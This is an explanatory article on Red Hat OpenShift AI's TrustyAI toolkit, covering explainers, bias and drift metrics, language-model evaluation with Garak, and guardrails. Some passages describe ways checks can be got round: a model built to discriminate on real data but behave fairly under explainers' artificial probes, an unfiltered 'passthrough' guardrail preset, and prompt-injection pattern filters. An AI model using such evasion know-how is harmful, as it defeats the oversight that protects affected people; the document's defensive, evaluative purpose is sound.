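# Red Hat OpenShift AI and the TrustyAI toolkit

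## What is OpenShift AI, and how did TrustyAI become part of it?

Red Hat OpenShift AI is a commercial platform that organisations use to build, deploy and monitor AI models. Red Hat, an open-source software company owned by IBM, called it OpenShift Data Science until 2023. TrustyAI is an open-source toolkit that comes with the platform. It lets users work out which inputs led to a prediction, measure whether a model favours one group of people over another, check whether incoming data still resembles the training data, test language models, and filter the text that goes into and out of them. TrustyAI started as an add-on to software for automating business decisions. Red Hat has since added it to the platform, removed most of it, and restored it.

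### The platform and where monitoring connects

OpenShift AI runs on containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. Kubernetes is an open-source system that starts containers, restarts them when they fail and spreads them over a group of machines (a cluster). OpenShift is Red Hat's extended version of Kubernetes, and OpenShift AI adds machine learning tools to it. Customers can rent OpenShift AI as a managed cloud service or install it themselves. Red Hat's *An open platform for AI models in the hybrid cloud* says they can install it even on networks with no outside connection.

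Red Hat builds OpenShift AI from Open Data Hub, a free community project where new features usually appear first. The two are so closely related that after an upgrade from version 2.11 to 2.12, some paying customers saw the Open Data Hub logo on their dashboard, a bug that Red Hat fixed in 2.13.

Red Hat's *Release notes* for version 2.10 (June 2024) describe OpenShift AI as a platform for developing, training, serving, testing and monitoring models. Development starts in a workbench, a container that a data scientist opens in the browser, usually with Jupyter notebooks and a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow already installed. The data scientist writes a pipeline for repeated work, such as preparing data and retraining, and the platform can run it on a schedule. The finished model goes into storage, and someone deploys it from there with KServe, an open-source model server for Kubernetes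 that gives the model a network address. An insurer's claims system, for example, could send the details of a claim to that address and get back an estimate of how likely the claim is to be approved.

TrustyAI monitors this last exchange. According to Red Hat's *Release notes* for version 2.24 (2025), the platform automatically configures an inference logger for KServe models. The logger sends a copy of each request and prediction to TrustyAI, which stores them and computes its metrics from them. In the insurer's case, these records contain nothing about the model's internal workings, but they are enough to compare acceptance rates between groups of applicants, or to notice that the applicants are much older than the people in the training data.

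According to Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Configuring TrustyAI*, a cluster administrator first enables the TrustyAI component and then installs the TrustyAI service in each project whose models the data scientists want to monitor. TrustyAI does not monitor models in projects without the service. Open Data Hub's *Overview of monitoring your AI systems* also says that an administrator enables the component. The TrustyAI developers call their toolkit "a default component" of both OpenShift AI and Open Data Hub, meaning that it ships with both platforms, but an administrator still has to enable it.

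### Origins in business automation

TrustyAI began inside Kogito, Red Hat's open-source project for business automation. Companies use such software to run programs called decision services, which take in a case, such as a loan application, and return a decision. In a 2024 introduction to TrustyAI, Red Hat attributed the toolkit's founding to demand from users in highly regulated industries such as financial services and healthcare.

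A decision service may consist entirely of hand-written rules, with no machine learning. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) argued in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* that decision services still need explaining, because a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be nearly as hard to follow as a neural network, and because many services include a trained model. Existing explanation methods suited these services poorly. Many of them use training data, which a set of rules doesn't have. They also tend to expect a flat row of numbers and categories, whereas a credit-scoring service may take in a customer profile containing a long list of transactions.

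The team treated every decision service as a black box, varying the input, recording the output, and building the explanation from the pairs. This works for both sets of rules and trained models, which probably made the later move to an AI platform easier. The early toolkit also included Audit UI, which VentureBeat described as a dashboard where business users or auditors could look up a past automated decision and see its inputs, its outcome and an explanation.

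Accounts differ on when this happened. According to Red Hat's 2024 introduction, TrustyAI started in 2019 and has been independent of Kogito since 2021. VentureBeat reported that it "arrived in Kogito last summer" and had just come out as a standalone package; the article appears to date from 2021, which would put the arrival in summer 2020. Yet in the May 2022 version of their paper, Geada and colleagues still called TrustyAI part of the Kogito ecosystem and linked to Java code in a Kogito repository. These dates are consistent if work began in 2019, TrustyAI reached Kogito's users in 2020 and it became available separately in 2021, while the main code stayed in Kogito for about another year. No published account gives that sequence, though, so "independent since 2021" is best read loosely.

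### The parts, and who maintains them

Four parts make up the core of the toolkit, and each serves a different kind of user.

- **The Java library** is the oldest active part. It contains the explanation algorithms and fairness metrics, for developers who want to build them into Java applications. Red Hat has called it the only such library in the Java ecosystem at the time of its initial development. That is slightly too strong, since Geada and colleagues mention SMILE, another Java library, which offered one of the same explanation methods but had gone without an official release since 2020.
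- **The Python library** is for data scientists, who mostly work in Python. It began as a wrapper around the Java code, so its users get Java's speed and can still pass in data from the usual Python tools, such as NumPy and Pandas.
- **The TrustyAI service** runs on the cluster and does the monitoring described above. Its users are the teams that keep models running in production. In late 2024 it handled only models that work on tabular data.
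- **The TrustyAI Operator** is for cluster administrators. An operator, in Kubernetes, is a program that installs another program and keeps it running.

Besides the monitoring service, the operator now manages the components for testing and filtering language models, so an administrator may install "TrustyAI" without any interest in bias metrics or explanations.

The TrustyAI developers name two supporters of the project, Red Hat and its owner, IBM. The project has no governance rules of its own and follows Open Data Hub's rules and code of conduct. Outsiders can join the community meetings, read the roadmap and take part in discussions. In its 2024 introduction, Red Hat presented this openness as a way to give people affected by AI decisions a say in what responsible AI means. It also called itself the largest contributor, but didn't give the number of contributors or its own share of the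 work, so there is little basis for judging how much say anyone else has. The open licence allows other firms to ship the code. The software vendor Alauda, for instance, offers its own build of TrustyAI, including the operator and the guardrails.

### What Red Hat's support labels mean

Red Hat gives each TrustyAI feature a support label, which partly determines whether a bank or hospital can rely on it. Red Hat fully supports general availability (GA) features in production. Customers can try Technology Preview features at their own risk. In its *Release notes* for version 2.13, Red Hat warned that preview features fall outside its production service agreements and "might not be functionally complete", and it recommended against using them in production. Two other labels are less common. Developer Preview features get no support and can be removed at any time, and Limited Availability features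 get support only for customers Red Hat has approved.

Red Hat decides support for a release separately from support for the features in it. It publishes Early Access builds ahead of some releases, and its *Release notes* for version 3.4 state that it does not support these builds "in any way". A fully supported release can also contain unsupported features. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Technology Preview features*, from the 3.5 documentation, has a heading for "3.4 GA Technology Preview features". The fact that a version of OpenShift AI includes TrustyAI therefore doesn't establish whether Red Hat supports TrustyAI in that version.

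### Into the platform, out, and back

The notebook version of TrustyAI seems to have come first. Red Hat's *Include Trusty AI notebook image out of the box*, an engineering ticket for OpenShift Data Science, carries the release number 1.25.0. A notebook image is a ready-made workbench, and this one included the TrustyAI library so that data scientists could run its algorithms by hand. Red Hat planned the monitoring of deployed models separately. In *Model explainability phase 0*, its engineers set out to begin with fairness and bias detection, despite the title.

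Red Hat's bug report *Creating DataScience Cluster fom DSC tab doesn't contain managementState for trustyai* shows that TrustyAI was one of the components administrators could configure by the release candidate for version 2.4, although it was missing from one of the default configuration views. Red Hat listed several more TrustyAI problems in its 2023 notice of fixes for version 2.5, which still used the name OpenShift Data Science. For example, the service could report itself ready before its containers were running, and it misread data of a certain shape. The new name, OpenShift AI, was in use by version 2.6.

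Red Hat then announced in *Chapter 4. Support removals* that it had removed bias monitoring from version 2.7, released in the first half of 2024, and that upgrading would delete it for customers who already had it. According to the engineering ticket for the change, Red Hat also planned to remove the operator from customers' clusters and to show only a deprecation notice to administrators who tried to turn TrustyAI back on. Red Hat kept and supported the notebook image, so data scientists could still test a model for bias by hand, but the platform no longer did this automatically while the model was in use.

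Red Hat gave no reason for the removal in either the release documentation or the ticket. It may have removed the component because it was not ready, which would be consistent with the faults in version 2.5, but nothing published connects those faults with the decision. A tester who upgraded from 2.6 to 2.8 found TrustyAI still running, and Red Hat classed the bug as serious enough to block the release until engineers had fixed it.

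The gap lasted until November 2024. In June 2024, version 2.10 still had the removal notice and offered no TrustyAI feature, even as a preview. Drift monitoring was the first to appear, as a Technology Preview in version 2.13, whose documentation still included the notice about bias detection. Red Hat referred customers to the Open Data Hub documentation for instructions. Drift monitoring was still a Technology Preview in version 2.14, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Technology Preview features* for that version.

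Bias monitoring returned in version 2.15, which SiliconANGLE (2024) covered on 12 November. Red Hat's *Release notes* for that version list both bias and drift monitoring as new features and no longer include the removal notice. Red Hat did not describe either as "general availability", but neither is in the preview chapter, which implies normal support. Bias monitoring came with dashboard charts, while drift monitoring had no user interface yet, though Red Hat promised one for later. Red Hat did not explain why it had removed bias monitoring or why it brought it back.

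Red Hat said data scientists could use the new tools to "evaluate deployed models for bias and fairness". SiliconANGLE made the stronger claim that the tools could prevent bias, for instance in a model that screens job applicants. But someone still has to retrain or withdraw a model to correct any disparity the tools measure.

### Language models and release 3.5

By then the TrustyAI community had tools for language models, and Red Hat added them to the commercial product in version 2.18, in early 2025. Red Hat's announcement, carried by Pipeline, listed guardrails as a Technology Preview. They check users' messages and models' answers for abusive language, personal information and other material that a company wants to keep out. ITdaily's *Red Hat Renews AI Portfolio for Hybrid Cloud Environments* reported that the same release included lm-eval, which tests models on tasks such as text comprehension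 and logical reasoning.

The older monitoring remained, but customers had to keep up with changes to the model servers it supported and to its configuration format. In late 2024 the TrustyAI service worked with two model servers, KServe and ModelMesh. Red Hat deprecated ModelMesh in version 2.19, according to *Chapter 5. Support removals* in its 3.5 documentation. Customers who still used ModelMesh had to move their models off it before upgrading to 3.0. From version 2.25, Red Hat also deprecated the older format for configuring the TrustyAI service.

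Most of the newer work concerns language models and agents. Version 3.4 included, as Technology Previews, a dashboard for running evaluations and a command-line tool for EvalHub, which runs benchmarks and collects the results. The Early Access builds of 3.5 added more previews, including pass marks for evaluations and guardrails on the tools that AI agents call. *Red Hat AI 3.5 expands AI safety and observability tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Red Hat launched version 3.5 in September 2026 with EvalHub itself generally available. The product still includes bias monitoring, which Red Hat's 3.5 documentation covers in *Chapter 4. Monitoring model bias*.

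## How does TrustyAI explain predictions and detect bias and drift?

TrustyAI's explanation methods deal with one prediction at a time, such as a single refused loan, while its bias and drift metrics summarise thousands.

Geada and colleagues chose three explanation methods: LIME to find out what affected a decision, SHAP to find out by how much, and counterfactuals to work out what to do differently next time. They recommend LIME for customers with no technical knowledge and SHAP for internal work such as auditing.

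### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant. LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs each through the model. It marks each feature in a copy as 1 if the value stayed close to the original and 0 if it did not, then fits a linear model that predicts the bank model's results from these marks, giving closer copies more weight. The coefficients are the explanation, so a large coefficient on income means the applicant's actual income strongly affected the result.

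In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the bank's model, $\pi_x$ defines what counts as close to the application $x$, $L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

The original LIME uses training data to decide how far to alter each number and which values count as close. Geada and colleagues changed the procedure so that it also works for hand-written rules, which have none. TrustyAI-LIME draws each altered number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on the original value, with a standard deviation of 1% of that value. An income of 50,000 would mostly stay between 49,000 and 51,000. (Taken literally, the formula never alters a value of zero.)

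Changes this small may give every copy the same result, leaving the linear model nothing to fit. If no more than 10% of the copies get a positive result, TrustyAI-LIME alters one more feature per copy, doubles the number of copies and tries again. It also discards copies with a proximity score below 0.8, whereas the original LIME keeps them at a low weight. Finally, it shrinks the coefficients of features that separate the two outcomes poorly.

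### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features so that the parts add up to the whole. In the loan example that Geada and colleagues give, the starting point is a 50% chance of acceptance. Income adds 10 points, age takes away 15, the number of children adds 22 and home ownership status takes away 30:

$$50 + 10 - 15 + 22 - 30 = 37\%$$

The model therefore refuses the loan, and home ownership counts most against the applicant. Open Data Hub reprints this example but swaps the labels for age and children in the table, though not in the text below it.

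The contributions are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout among players. To find a feature's contribution, SHAP compares the model's output with and without that feature, over many combinations of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences. Because most models can't run with a feature missing, SHAP substitutes values from a set of background data, so every contribution is relative to that data.

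Geada and colleagues show how much the choice of background matters with a function that adds up its inputs. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4] and a background of zeros, SHAP gives contributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4. When they instead use a background of 100 points drawn at random between 0 and 10, the starting point becomes 20.36 and the contributions become −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The starting point and contributions still add up to 10, apart from rounding. Every contribution is now negative because every input is below its background average of about 5.

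TrustyAI offers three ways to build the background. It can take random rows from the training data, summarise the data as cluster centres, or generate inputs that all give a chosen output. With the third method, a bank could compare each applicant with one who was certain to be accepted. In a test on Californian house prices, the random and clustered backgrounds gave much the same explanations as the full training set of 16,512 rows. A generated background based on the cheapest house gave quite different explanations, with almost all the contributions positive. All of these explanations are valid, but an applicant who receives a SHAP explanation needs to know what they are being compared with.

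### How reliable LIME and SHAP are

In 2022, Geada and colleagues compared their versions with the official ones on XAI-Bench, a public set of tests. They used nine combinations of dataset and model and seven quality metrics, for a total of 63 comparisons per method.

| | TrustyAI-LIME | TrustyAI-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against the official version | 1.8 to 3.7 times faster | 4.5 minutes in total, against 5.6 |
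| Quality comparisons won | 36 of 63 | 37 of 63 |

The speed gain for LIME is clear, but the quality margins are small. TrustyAI-LIME won 36 of 63 quality comparisons, and a fair coin tossed 63 times would give at least that many heads about one time in six. It won 14 of the 18 comparisons that measured closeness to exact Shapley values, but only 22 of the other 45. TrustyAI-SHAP was slower than the official version on decision trees.

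Two further tests, on a credit-scoring neural network, were more favourable to TrustyAI-LIME. The first measured how often ignoring the top-ranked features reversed the decision or at least halved the model's score. TrustyAI-LIME performed better whether the team ignored one feature or ten. The second measured stability, since LIME alters its copies at random and two runs on the same application can differ. TrustyAI-LIME's coefficients were 72% stable, against 63% and 65% for two settings of the official version. The three did not differ noticeably in how consistently they selected the same features.

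The team ran no user studies, arguing that these may measure whether an explanation seems plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a test of faithfulness, but it means the recommendation of LIME for non-experts is not based on evidence from non-experts.

A broader objection is that methods of this kind often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite experiments with six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They reply that many such methods compute different things, so agreement would be strange. They advise checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same background, and measuring each method's approximation error, before calling the results a real disagreement. They also consider it correct for an explanation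 to depend on the background, provided the user states which one was used. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a loan applicant who gets one list of reasons and isn't told what choices produced it.

Changing the model can change the explanation too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP to compare models that make the same predictions, and found that their attributions can still differ depending on the class of model. A bank that replaced one type of model with another might therefore give customers different reasons for identical decisions.

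*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how sorting numerical features into bins affects explanations. With three bins, SHAP values changed by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between repeated runs. The top of the ranking never changed. These results suggest that TrustyAI users can rely on the first few features but should run LIME more than once before interpreting the rest.

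The most serious problem is that an explanation can fail to reveal discrimination. In its insurance example, Red Hat suggests checking whether race or gender is among the important features behind a denied claim and sending the claim for manual review if it is. But a model can discriminate through proxies such as postcode. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), SHAP divides credit between a protected attribute and its proxies according to how they correlate, which can hide the discrimination. A developer can also hide it on purpose. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial inputs, and Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but not on artificial inputs. So it makes sense to investigate when gender appears among the important features, but the model may still discriminate when it doesn't appear.

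### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets the desired outcome. Geada and colleagues treat finding one as a constraint problem and pass it to OptaPlanner, an open-source solver. A candidate that breaks a hard constraint is unacceptable:

- The model's output must match the desired outcome.
- Features that the user has marked as fixed, such as age, must not change.
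- The model's confidence must reach a minimum, if the user sets one.

The soft constraints rank the remaining candidates, with those that make smaller changes to fewer features ranked higher. The user must also set a permitted range for each feature. OptaPlanner then builds a first candidate and repeatedly tries nearby ones, keeping a list of recent moves so that it doesn't keep returning to the same candidates.

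The team tried this on a credit card model with four features. The model rejected a 21-year-old applicant with a debt score of 3.5, five years of employment and an income of $100,000. OptaPlanner found that raising the debt score to about 4.02 would get the application approved. The search took about two seconds and changed one feature, while Alibi, a rival toolkit, took 52 seconds and changed three.

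This is a valid counterfactual, but if the score measures how much the applicant owes, it amounts to advice to borrow more. The model would also have approved the application at a debt score of about 0.7, and with more confidence, but OptaPlanner did not return that answer because it was further from the original. A user who anticipated the problem could have avoided it by capping the permitted range at the applicant's current debt.

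The search found counterfactuals for 197 of 200 random applications to the same model, or 98.5%, although the paper's conclusion gives 99.85%. Nearly all of these counterfactuals changed a single feature. The team also tested 20 applicants from a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features. With one of the two models, TrustyAI changed about 12 features on average, while one method in DiCE, another toolkit, changed fewer than two. Geada and colleagues cite two as a sensible maximum.

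### Which explainers the platform includes

All three methods are in the TrustyAI library, which a data scientist can run in a notebook. Open Data Hub, the community platform, documents LIME and SHAP for deployed models through the command line, but not counterfactuals. TrustyAI's separate add-on for the KServe model server, described in *KServe explainer*, also offers LIME and SHAP.

Red Hat's *Monitoring your AI systems*, the guide for OpenShift AI 3.2, covers bias and drift but has no chapter on explainers. Red Hat's training page, *Monitoring Data Science Models*, lists the product's TrustyAI functions as bias monitoring, drift monitoring, language model evaluation and guardrails. Customers who want explanations will therefore probably have to run the TrustyAI library themselves, and may want to ask Red Hat what support comes with it.

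### How the service collects predictions

The TrustyAI service calculates bias and drift metrics from the records that KServe's logger sends it. In version 3.5, according to Red Hat, the service stores these records in files or in a MariaDB database. By default, it recalculates every metric every five seconds and, with file storage, uses the latest 5,000 predictions. For an insurer with 50 claims a day, those predictions cover 100 days, so a sudden change in the model's behaviour would take weeks to show up fully in the metrics.

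The service supports only models that run on OpenVINO Model Server, one of several programs that KServe can use to run a model. Red Hat warns that having models that run on other servers in the same project can cause errors. The server requirement may restrict many customers more than any limitation of the statistical methods.

### Bias metrics

OpenShift AI's two bias metrics compare how often two groups get the favourable outcome. The user specifies the protected attribute, the unprivileged group (which may be at a disadvantage) and the privileged group (which may be favoured). Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's rate, and disparate impact ratio (DIR) is the unprivileged group's rate divided by the privileged group's rate.

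| Unprivileged group approved | Privileged group approved | SPD | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2% | −0.01 | 0.5 |

In its 3.5 documentation, Red Hat calls a model reasonably fair if its SPD is between −0.1 and 0.1. It sets no fixed threshold for DIR and gives 0.8 to 1.2 only as an example. By these figures, the first case fails both tests. The second passes on SPD even though one group is twice as likely to be approved, but it fails badly on DIR. If a lender approves fewer than 10% of the privileged group, SPD can't fall below −0.1 even if the lender rejects everyone else. At high approval rates, a model can fail on SPD and pass on DIR, so it is safer to monitor both. For example, if a lender approves 85% of the unprivileged group and 96% of the privileged group, SPD is −0.11 and DIR is 0.89.

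The SPD range is a policy choice about how much disparity to tolerate. Red Hat suggests that a difference within the range may be due to other factors, such as sample size, but this is mostly wrong with the default window. If 5,000 predictions split evenly between two groups with approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, so a gap of 0.1 is seven times what chance would typically produce.

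Open Data Hub has a worked example with two loan models, Alpha and Beta. On simulated live data, Alpha's SPD ended at about 0.09, within the range, and Beta's ended at −0.274. Beta predicted that every applicant who did not identify as male would default, while Alpha predicted default for about a quarter of them. By the end, none of the new applicants were men. The men in the comparison presumably came from earlier records still in the window, so the SPD reflects changes in who was applying as well as in how the model treated a group.

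The bias metrics also work only if the protected attribute is a field in the logged data. A bank that keeps gender out of its model, perhaps to avoid discrimination, has no gender column in that data, so it can't use these metrics to monitor the model for gender bias.

There is also an objection to the idea of a single fairness score. Suppose that 70% of privileged applicants and 50% of unprivileged applicants would repay a loan (their base rates). A model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, and these rates are the same for both groups. In that sense it treats them equally. Yet it approves 69% of the privileged group (0.9 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%) and 55% of the unprivileged group, which gives an SPD of −0.14. In general, when a model has the same approval rates $t$ for people who would repay and $f$ for people who would not in both groups,

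$$\text{SPD} = (t - f)(b_u - b_p)$$

where $b_u$ and $b_p$ are the two base rates. If the base rates differ, SPD can be zero only when $t = f$, which means that the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. A lender has to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates.

One reply is that base rates are not neutral, so if past discrimination left one group poorer, a lender or regulator may have good reason to want equal approval rates anyway. Another is that SPD helps identify models to investigate even if it is a poor basis for judging them unfair, because a gap of 0.14 is worth investigating whatever its cause. Both replies are sound, but neither supports Red Hat's statement that a value outside the range "indicates that the model is unfair". The logged requests and predictions aren't enough to determine whether the model is unfair either, because they don't include who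 repaid.

### Drift tests

A model can also become unreliable because the people or cases it handles have changed. TrustyAI's *Drift metrics* compares this to sitting an exam on material you didn't study. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Monitoring data drift*, from the documentation for version 3.4, lists four tests:

- **MeanShift** compares the average of each column in the live data with its average in the training data.
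- **KSTest**, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, looks for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of a column.
- **ApproxKSTest** is a cheaper approximation of KSTest for large datasets.
- **FourierMMD** compares the distributions in a way that can pick up subtler changes.

Users have to set up drift tests from the command line. They need to be careful with alerts because a value near 0 is a sign of drift in the first three tests, but in FourierMMD a value near 1 is.

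Red Hat demonstrates MeanShift on a credit card model with four features. The data scientist uploads 1,000 training records tagged "TRAINING" and requests the metric with that tag as the reference. TrustyAI then calculates a p-value for each feature and for the model's output. All five p-values start at 1 because the only data so far are the training data. Next, the data scientist sends the model a stream of simulated applications. The p-values for age, credit score and the model's acceptance probability drop to 0, while those for years of employment and years of education fall to 0.34 and 0.82. Red Hat's cut-off is 0.05, so the first three have drifted and there is no significant evidence that the other two have.

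The p-value is the probability of a difference between the training and live data at least as large as the one observed, if both came from the same distribution. Red Hat describes it less strictly, as the probability that the two sets of data come from the same distribution. Testing five independent columns with a cut-off of 0.05 gives a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have drifted when nothing has changed.

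MeanShift works best when the values in each column are normally distributed, and it can miss changes that leave the average alone. If a lender's applicants were all about 40 and are now half 20 and half 60, the mean age is the same and MeanShift may show nothing, but KSTest would find a large gap between the two distributions. None of the four tests measures accuracy. In a recession, for example, applicants with the same incomes and credit scores as before may default more often, and the model's predictions would get worse without any drift in its inputs.

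## How does TrustyAI test and filter language models?

With TrustyAI, a team can run evaluations on a language model before deployment and rely on guardrails afterward. The toolkit's bias and drift metrics are of little use for a language model because its inputs and outputs are text.

### Evaluation jobs

An evaluation job sends prompts to a model and scores the replies. In EvalHub, the user gives the model's address and picks a benchmark. Red Hat Developer's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) defines a benchmark as a preset that fixes the task, the datasets, the way to process them and the metrics to record.

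EvalHub leaves the scoring to separate evaluation frameworks and collects their results. In its documentation for the 3.5 early-access builds, Red Hat names four:

| Framework | What it tests | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | Knowledge and reasoning | Share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly |
| RAGAS | Systems that look up documents and give them to the model with the question | Share of claims in an answer that the documents support |
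| Garak | Behaviour when someone tries to provoke a harmful reply | Share of replies that pass an automatic check |
| GuideLLM | Speed | Waiting time when many users send requests at once |

For a multiple-choice question, LM Evaluation Harness usually calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, rather than having the model write one. It takes the most probable answer as the model's choice and compares it with the correct answer.

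The user can also set the number of questions and the maximum length of a reply, both of which affect the score. For example, if the maximum is too short, a model that reasons at length may run out of space before it answers.

In the second early-access build of 3.5, Red Hat added pass thresholds to the dashboard as a Technology Preview. The user sets a minimum score between 0 and 100 for a benchmark or a whole suite, and EvalHub marks the result as a pass or fail. The API uses a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, so 70 in the dashboard is 0.7 in the API. The default threshold depends on the benchmark.

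Passing or failing a threshold is a more reliable result when the evaluation uses more questions. Suppose a model would answer 72% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and the threshold is 70%. With 100 randomly chosen questions, the model would fail nearly three times in ten by chance. With 1,000 questions, it would fail about 7% of the time. If a team runs a short evaluation to save computing time, a narrow pass or fail is therefore weak evidence of whether the model meets the threshold.

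### Garak scores in the model catalogue

*Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) describes Garak as an open-source vulnerability scanner that NVIDIA developed. Garak sends a model prompts designed to provoke bad responses, then automatically checks the responses.

In version 3.5 (September 2026), the model catalogue shows Garak results for models that Red Hat has validated, so customers can see them without running the tests themselves. According to Red Hat, the results cover safety, exposure of personal information and toxicity, and customers can use them to compare models.

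The scores apply to the model as Red Hat tested it. A bank that deploys the model will add its own instructions, connect it to its own documents and perhaps train it further, and any of these can change how it replies. The bank would be wise to run Garak again on its own version, which it can do through EvalHub. A good score means only that the model handled Garak's prompts well according to Garak's automatic checks, which can be wrong. It does not measure whether the model gives correct answers about mortgages or treats customers equally.

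### One request through the Guardrails Orchestrator

Red Hat's first guardrail service, the TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator, is based on IBM's open-source Foundation Model Stack (FMS) Guardrails Orchestrator. Red Hat announced guardrails as a preview with version 2.18, and Red Hat Research Quarterly gives 2.19 as the earliest version with the Orchestrator.

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's chatbot about a payment and includes a card number.

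1. The chatbot sends the message to the Orchestrator, which sits between the chatbot and the model.
2. The Orchestrator passes the text to the input detectors. If one of them flags the card number, the request stops there and the chatbot gets a warning in place of an answer.
3. If no detector flags anything, the Orchestrator sends the message to the model.
4. The Orchestrator passes the model's answer to the output detectors, and the customer sees the answer only if it gets through those too.

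An administrator can define several presets, each with its own set of detectors and its own web address. The sample configuration in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* includes a preset called "passthrough" that has no detectors. This is useful for testing, but in production anyone who can reach that address can use the model without filtering.

### Patterns, classifiers and thresholds

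The simplest detectors look for patterns in the text. The Orchestrator comes with patterns for credit card numbers, email addresses, US social security and phone numbers, UK postcodes and internet addresses, and customers can write their own. Other built-in detectors check whether text is valid JSON, XML or YAML, which is useful when another program has to read the model's output in one of these data formats.

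Pattern matching misses insults that aren't listed in the patterns, so the Orchestrator can use text classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Red Hat's example is IBM's granite-guardian-hap-38m, a small model for detecting hate, abuse and profanity. It runs on its own server, and the Orchestrator sends it text over the network.

A classifier returns a numbered label, and the administrator specifies which labels are safe. By default, only label 0 is. With a four-class model, the administrator might list 0 and 1 as safe, so that a prediction of 2 or 3 triggers the guardrail. If someone switched to a classifier that used 0 for abusive text and 1 for harmless text but kept the default, the guardrail would block harmless text and let abuse through.

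The administrator also sets a threshold for each detector. Red Hat calls 0.5 a safe starting point but says the best value varies by detector. For a classifier that gives each message a score between 0 and 1, a lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless messages. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, written with Hamel Husain, warns that people often lose a lot of performance by keeping a default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. The warning concerns a newer kind of classifier, but it applies here too because 0.5 may not be the right balance between missed abuse and annoyed customers for a particular bank.

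The Orchestrator records each detector's requests, detections, errors and processing time. An administrator can use these figures to calculate that a detector flags, for example, 4% of messages. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged messages to estimate how many should have been flagged.

### The move to NeMo Guardrails

Red Hat later added NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework from NVIDIA, as a Technology Preview in version 3.3 and has fully supported it since 3.4. In the 3.5 documentation, Red Hat labels the FMS version "legacy", says it will deprecate it in a future release, and tells customers to use NeMo Guardrails instead.

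| | FMS Guardrails | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Central component | Orchestrator, written in Rust | NeMo server, written in Python |
| Where detectors run | Outside the Orchestrator | Inside the NeMo server, with connections to outside detectors if needed |
| Order of checks | Fixed in a configuration file | Programmable |

The difference in the last row probably matters most to customers. In NeMo, a check is called a rail, and developers write the logic that connects rails in the Colang language. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* gives an example that counts the words in a message. It blocks a message of more than 100 words and asks the user to shorten it. If the message has between 80 and 100 words, it comments on the length and carries on. The same approach would let a bank run a slow check only on messages that a fast one flags as doubtful.

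Running detectors inside the server requires fewer services to deploy and fewer network calls. However, a heavy detector may compete for resources with everything else on that server, whereas FMS customers could run a busy classifier on separate hardware.

Red Hat has given only brief reasons for the change. Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) refers to a partnership with NVIDIA to develop and support the framework, which it calls "enterprise-ready" and programmable. When Red Hat switched the playground in its Gen AI Studio to NeMo, in the first early-access build of 3.5, it said the checks would be "more reliable and consistent". The claim is plausible, since a single framework now covers jailbreaks, personal information, harmful content and made-up facts, but Red Hat published no measurements with it.

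Customers don't need an NVIDIA subscription. Red Hat has removed the rails that depend on other companies' paid, closed-source services, so the OpenShift AI edition has fewer rails than NVIDIA's original. Red Hat also contributes code to the project, including a rail that its engineers wrote to run Hugging Face classifiers. Customers got that rail in version 3.5.

### Why a password pattern blocks the wrong messages

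Red Hat's quickstart for NeMo Guardrails sets up two rails that don't need a language model. One uses Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal information, to detect email addresses, phone numbers and people's names. The other blocks any message that contains a listed pattern, such as the words "password", "secret" and "token" or anything formatted like a social security number.

Red Hat tests the pattern with the message "Here is my password for the system", and the rail blocks it as intended. But the pattern doesn't detect whether the user has disclosed a password. The rail would also block a customer who asks "How do I reset my password?", which is probably one of the most common questions a support chatbot gets, and it would let through a message that contains a password without using the word.

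The Presidio rail has a similar problem. Red Hat shows it blocking "My name is John Smith", so a customer who includes their name in a request gets no help. NeMo has another rail that masks personal information and lets the rest of the message through, which would suit most support chatbots better.

The quickstart is a demonstration, and Red Hat doesn't recommend its patterns for real use, but the password example is typical of how patterns fail. Rob Geada, who co-wrote the TrustyAI paper, wrote a more careful set of over 30 patterns to catch prompt injection, which is text intended to override a model's instructions. Red Hat Developer reports that they still blocked a user who wanted to turn off a webcam filter and another who needed help putting a laptop into recovery mode.

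A language model can act as a judge instead. NeMo sends the model the user's message and a written policy, and the model answers yes or no to whether the message should be blocked. Red Hat's sample policy has ten rules, such as no abusive language and no sharing of personal information. A question about resetting a password breaks none of them, so the model should answer no.

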